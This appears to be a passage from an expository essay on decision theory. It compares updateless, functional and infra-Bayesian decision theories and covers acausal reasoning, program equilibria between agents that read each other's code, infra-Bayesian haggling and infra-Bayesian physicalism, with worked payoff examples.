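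A UDT agent's utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". In Bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. A selfish person might reason that a simulation ends no matter what it chooses, so only a real person's choice matters, and a real person should take Right. Humans seem to have this selfish attitude, but UDT can't represent it. In IBDT, loss depends on the agent's own acts and observations, so the agent can care about what happens to itself. By my derivation, it still takes Left, because it weighs the futures that were possible for it before it saw the bomb.

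UDT also assumes that the agent can read its own source code, which humans can't do. IBDT drops this assumption, because its agent can learn how its policy affects the world without knowing how it computes the policy.

It is also hard to say how far back an updateless agent should go when it judges its policy. Suppose the mugger replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, and asks for $100 if the digit is even. Once the agent has calculated the digit, it knows that the other outcome was mathematically impossible. To pay, it must judge its policy as if it had not yet done the calculation. But an agent that judged everything as if it had not yet calculated anything would be relying on a very ignorant version of itself. Dai writes that it is unclear how to make the most obvious form of *logical updatelessness* work. If the game repeats with new digits that take too much computation to find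 in advance, an IBDT learner could treat them like coin tosses. For a single digit, IBDT has no obvious advantage, and Kosoy considers the choice of starting point subjective in any case.

Several of Dai's other puzzles involve more than one agent. For example, a few CDT agents in a mostly updateless population can do better than the updateless agents by exploiting their willingness to cooperate.

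In March 2024, Appel began a planned series of ten posts on UDT1.01, a version of updateless decision theory. Outside critics remain unpersuaded. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues at length against FDT, though it is broadly sympathetic to the community that developed the theory.

### How close the relationship is

Before infra-Bayesianism had its present name, Kosoy wrote that agents of this kind solve all Newcomb-like problems automatically and are "effectively a rigorous version of UDT". The first claim was too strong, as the full-box game shows. The second is partly right, because IBDT defines hypotheses, policies and updates exactly and, like UDT, has the agent carry out a plan chosen from the prior. But much of the rigour comes from replacing the hardest part of UDT. Dai wanted an agent to work out, from its own code and a description of the world,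 what depends on its choice, whereas an IBDT agent starts with hypotheses that already specify this. IBDT also judges policies by their worst case, while UDT uses an average, so the two can disagree even when given the same information about a predictor.

The 2025 presentation of the theory makes the more modest claim that IBDT approximates FDT, with the advantage that a learning agent can run it as code. The two theories' recommendations are fairly close for pseudocausal problems that repeat many times with a known error rate. The approximation is poor in the full-box game when the predictor is very accurate and there are few rounds, because an FDT agent already has a clear reason to one-box in the first round. So far, a learning agent can run IBDT as code only for very small problems.

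## Agents that model one another

The predictors so far have followed fixed rules, such as filling the box for anyone they expect to one-box. But a predictor can also be an agent with its own aims that is still deciding what to do. Each agent then has to consider what the other will infer about it.

### Acausal reasoning

*Acausal reasoning* means choosing while taking into account what other agents infer about one's choice, when neither side can causally affect the other. Kosoy gave an example in a second interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. One agent likes apples but lives in a universe better suited to bananas, while another likes bananas but lives in a universe where apples grow well. If each can work out how the other thinks, each may grow the other's favourite fruit, and both gain as long as they value fruit they will never see.

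Suppose each agent's favourite fruit grows better in the other's universe, and each universe can produce either ten of the fruit that grows well there or two of the other. Each agent gets two if both grow their own favourite and ten if both grow the other's. But whatever the other agent does, an agent gets two more by growing its own favourite, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma.

### A dilemma against an imperfect copy

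In the standard version, the agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the other player is an imperfect copy that makes the same choice as the agent with probability *q*. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 3*q*, and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*. The agent therefore cooperates when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 0.714. When *q* is 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

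If the copy matches cooperators with probability *q*₁ and defectors with probability *q*₂, the condition becomes 3*q*₁ + 4*q*₂ > 5. Matching defectors matters more, because a defector gains 4 from a mismatch while a cooperator loses 3.

A CDT agent defects at every *q*, since defecting gains 2 if the copy cooperates and 1 if it doesn't. An FDT agent's choice depends on why the two choices match. If the copy runs the agent's decision function and sometimes makes a mistake in carrying out the result, the FDT agent uses the same threshold as an EDT agent. If two players tend to match only because they grew up in the same town, and their reasoning has nothing in common, an FDT agent treats the other's choice as fixed and defects.

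IBDT can give either answer, depending on what its set contains. The agent gets the threshold of 5/7 only if it treats the copy as a predictor with an error rate of 1 − *q*. The set then contains one environment that assumes the agent cooperates, in which the copy cooperates with probability *q*, and another that assumes the agent defects, in which the copy defects with probability *q*. In either environment, departing from the assumed action leads to Nirvana. If the set contains only the claim that the copy may do anything, the worst case is that the copy defects, so cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth 1.

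An agent can also hold both hypotheses. Suppose it gives weight *w* to the linked copy with *q* at 0.9, and the rest to the hypothesis that the copy may do anything. Cooperating is worth 2.7*w* and defecting is worth 1.4*w* + (1 − *w*), so the agent cooperates if *w* is above about 0.43. The agent needs a hypothesis that includes the link, because applying the worst-case rule does not reveal it.

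### When the predictor is also choosing

The calculation takes *q* as given, which makes the copy part of a Newcombian problem, with a fixed map from policy to observations. If the other player is still deciding, no such map exists, because that player's action depends on its forecast of the agent, and the agent's policy depends on a forecast of that player.

Accurate forecasts may not determine the outcome. If each player cooperates exactly when it expects the other to cooperate, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with accurate forecasts. Now suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and one wants to match while the other wants to differ. If each chooses its best response to its forecast without randomizing, at least one forecast must be wrong.

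If an infra-Bayesian agent includes every possible behaviour of the other player in its set, it gets only what it can guarantee alone, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. *Fixed Points in Mortal Population Games* points out that an agent can secure this amount by learning its own rewards, without learning anything about the other player. An agent that gets only this amount forgoes most of what repeated play offers. According to the folk theorem, a repeated game has an equilibrium for any achievable combination of payoffs that gives every player more than the minimum the others can force on it.

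If two Bayesian players are equally complex, neither can generally include the other in its list of hypotheses, so realizability fails. John Nachbar identified a further problem, which Norman (2022) explains in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*. In most games, beliefs that allow players to learn any strategy in a restricted set lead them to best responses outside that set. Norman shows that players can still converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing strategy alone, if they can learn *optimal* play. This is possible in an important class of games, including coordination games.

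### Programs that read each other

One way to remove the circularity is to have each player submit a program that can read the other's source code before acting. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate even in a single round, and they form a *program equilibrium* because neither player gains by submitting a different program, against which CliqueBot would defect. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that such equilibria can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimax value, the lowest payoff the other player can force on it.

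CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. The paper's alternative is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Two of these programs cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. According to the theorem, if one can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", then X is provable. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If X had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make X true. Since this can itself be proved, X is provable, and both programs cooperate. The paper extends the theorem to programs that can search only proofs of limited length.

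In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that can choose its move by simulating the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and the rest copy it. With ε at 0.05, the average chain has 19 simulations. Suppose a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. A program that always defects against this one then averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, while one that cooperates gets 3.

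*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this program is easy to implement and works against programs that are hard to interpret. Oesterheld analyses the chain of simulations as a repeated game, but his results fall far short of Tennenholtz's theorem.

Simulation tolerates differences in code, but errors can build up along the chain. Suppose every run of a program, simulated or real, has a 1% chance of producing the wrong act. By my calculation, two of Oesterheld's programs then cooperate at these rates:

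| ε | Average number of simulations | Chance that each program cooperates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 4 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 86% |
| 0.001 | 999 | 52% |

With a small ε, each program follows the other closely, but the chain becomes so long that errors make the result almost a coin toss. A larger ε shortens the chain but makes the program easier to exploit. At ε = 0.2, a program that always defects averages a payoff of 1.8.

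*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines what happens when programs that rely on different methods meet. A simulator and a proof searcher can cooperate. If there were a proof that the simulator cooperates, the searcher would find it and cooperate, and the simulator would copy its move. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

Once one player has fixed its program, the other faces an ordinary Newcombian problem again. But the players still have to choose their programs, and two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism did not yet have a good solution for games between agents that can read each other's code.

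### Haggling

*Infra-Bayesian Haggling*, which develops an idea of Kosoy's, proposes a way for agents in repeated games to reach cooperation by lowering their demands. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the others behave. It picks the hypothesis with the highest payoff for itself, follows the best policy under that hypothesis, and switches to another when an observation refutes it. The list always includes the hypothesis that anything may happen, which no observation can refute.

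In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both agents start by demanding nearly 3, on the hypothesis that the other will cooperate while they defect. Both defect, so both hypotheses fail, and the agents try less ambitious ones. If they lower their demands at a similar rate, they should eventually cooperate most of the time. For this to happen, their hypotheses must include enough "password" hypotheses, under which the other agent will cooperate after a particular sequence of acts, so that the two can start cooperating at the same time. An agent that lowers its demands much faster than the other may end up with only 1.

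The proposal includes a proof that a patient agent gets at least the guaranteed value of any true hypothesis on its list, provided it can always return to each hypothesis's starting state. It also includes a conjecture that two agents usually reach an outcome that neither can improve on without hurting the other. In a review, Kosoy wrote that the argument for this conjecture was informal and that nobody had yet stated it rigorously.

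With three players, haggling can fail. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each demand 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if their demands are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. Under any other combination of demands, everyone gets nothing. If all three start at 3 and lower their demands together, Alice and Bob stop at 2, although (3, 3, 1) would be better for everyone.

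The current version of the proposal also can't describe an opponent that makes random mistakes, because its hypotheses list which acts are possible but assign no probabilities to them. An opponent that cooperates 99% of the time therefore fits only the hypothesis that anything may happen, or looks for a while like one that defects exactly once in every 100 rounds. For agents that predict each other imperfectly, this seems to me a bigger limitation than the missing proofs, though its author hopes to extend the proposal to probabilistic hypotheses.

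### An agent that looks for itself in the world

In all these models, a sharp boundary separates the agent from its environment. But a predictor may run the agent's own program, so the agent's reasoning can happen on both sides of that boundary. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) removes the boundary. Its hypotheses describe the physical world together with the outputs of computations, including those the agent has not carried out. For example, an agent that hasn't worked out 7 × 9 can still believe that a calculator will show whatever the answer is.

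The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the world runs it. It counts a program as running if the physical world would look different had the program given a different output. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers two outputs its program could give on the input "red room", such as lifting the left hand or lifting the right. If the world would look different in the two cases under the hypothesis, then the world is running the program on that input, so the agent can expect to see a red room.

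The answer to whether the world runs a program can also be a probability. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0. The two distributions share at least 0.3 on "lit" and 0.1 on "unlit", an overlap of 0.4, so the agent can be sure only that the world runs the program with a probability of at least 0.6. The number of copies of the program doesn't matter. Kosoy asks whether a computer with thicker wires would contain more copies, and concludes that there is no clear way to count them.

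When applied to Newcomb's problem, the test measures the predictor's skill. Suppose the predictor is right about one-boxers at a rate of *q*₁ and about two-boxers at a rate of *q*₂. By my calculation, the contents of the box alone then show that the world runs the agent's program with a probability of at least *q*₁ + *q*₂ − 1. This number also determines whether one-boxing has the higher expected value, and it is zero for a predictor that ignores the agent's reasoning.

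The method requires sets of distributions. Kosoy says that if the agent had a single distribution, nearly every program would count as running, because the agent could not leave the outputs unspecified and compare the alternatives. To choose a policy, the agent restricts each set to the cases in which its program follows that policy, then applies the worst-case rule.

When a predictor simulates a selfish agent, the simulation counts as an experience of the agent, so the agent can incur the loss from a situation that never arises outside the predictor. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artefact that a less selfish loss function should avoid.

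### Whether more computation is always better

Under the *monotonicity* requirement in the 2021 version, an agent's loss may never rise when the world runs more computations. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it experiences a red room and whether it experiences a green one. No outcome may then be worse than experiencing neither room or better than experiencing both, even if the agent hates green rooms.

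The requirement arises because a physical description can show that the world runs a program but not that it doesn't, since a finer description might reveal the program somewhere. If an agent wants a program not to run, the worst case is that the program runs anyway, whatever the agent does.

Kosoy calls the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. The theory requires a selfish agent to treat death as the worst possible outcome. More generally, it implies that a world full of suffering can't be worse than no world at all, though many people think it can. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that people who prefer death may give some weight to an afterlife. They also consider accepting the consequence. None of these replies is convincing as it stands, and a theory that can't represent the wish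 to prevent suffering would describe human values poorly.

In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removed the requirement by changing the test. Roughly, the new test keeps the cases in which the world runs as few computations as the hypothesis allows, so an agent can believe that a program isn't running and prefer that it not run. The drawback is that learning more can add possibilities. For example, an agent that knows nothing about how computations relate to physics becomes certain that they are unrelated. If it then learns a program's output, it concludes that the world runs the program, a possibility it had ruled out.

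Kosoy and Appel had already considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Nobody has tested whether it does, because the theory still has no regret bounds for physicalist agents. The objection about preferences has an answer, but that answer may weaken the learning guarantees that are the main argument for infra-Bayesianism.

### Where physicalism departs from updateless decision theory

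IBDT has no preference in the full-box game with a perfect predictor, but Kosoy says that a physicalist agent takes one box in a straightforward version of the repeated game. This is probably because the box's contents depend on what the agent's program does with the input "full box". The world therefore runs the program on that input even when the box is empty, and the agent's policy controls the result.

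*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* states that physicalist agents use FDT but don't always follow a policy UDT would choose. A UDT agent's policy governs every run of its program, including runs that start with false memories. Kosoy and Appel reject this because an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. Their agent controls its program's output only when its memories are real, meaning that the world ran the program at each earlier step and the program acted as the memories record.

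Kosoy gives two cases in which this matters. In the first, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed, and the agent isn't allowed to randomise. A UDT agent one-boxes after either button and gets $1,000,000. A physicalist agent that intends to press A doesn't regard the version that pressed B as itself, so it can't predict what that version would do. In the worst case, that version takes both boxes and the opaque box is empty. The agent may therefore take both boxes too, and get $1,000.

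The other case adds a light that could be red or green but is in fact always red. After seeing it, the agent presses A or B and plays Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the box if the agent would one-box after green and A, *or* after green and B. The best policy is to two-box after red and one-box after green, which never appears. A UDT agent does this and gets $1,001,000. A physicalist agent may two-box after either colour, because if it remembered seeing green, it would conclude that its assumptions about the world were wrong.

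The "or" in the rule seems to matter because the predictor doesn't need to know which button the agent would press after green, so nothing in the world depends on that choice. By the physicalist test, the world need not run that step of the agent's program, and a memory of having pressed A after green isn't a real one. In the full-box game, no such step is missing before the agent sees the full box.

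The memory rule is reasonable for an agent that has to learn, but the button case suggests that it excludes too much. The agent knows its own source code and could work out what it would do after pressing B, but it treats that behavior as unknown and so gives up $999,000.
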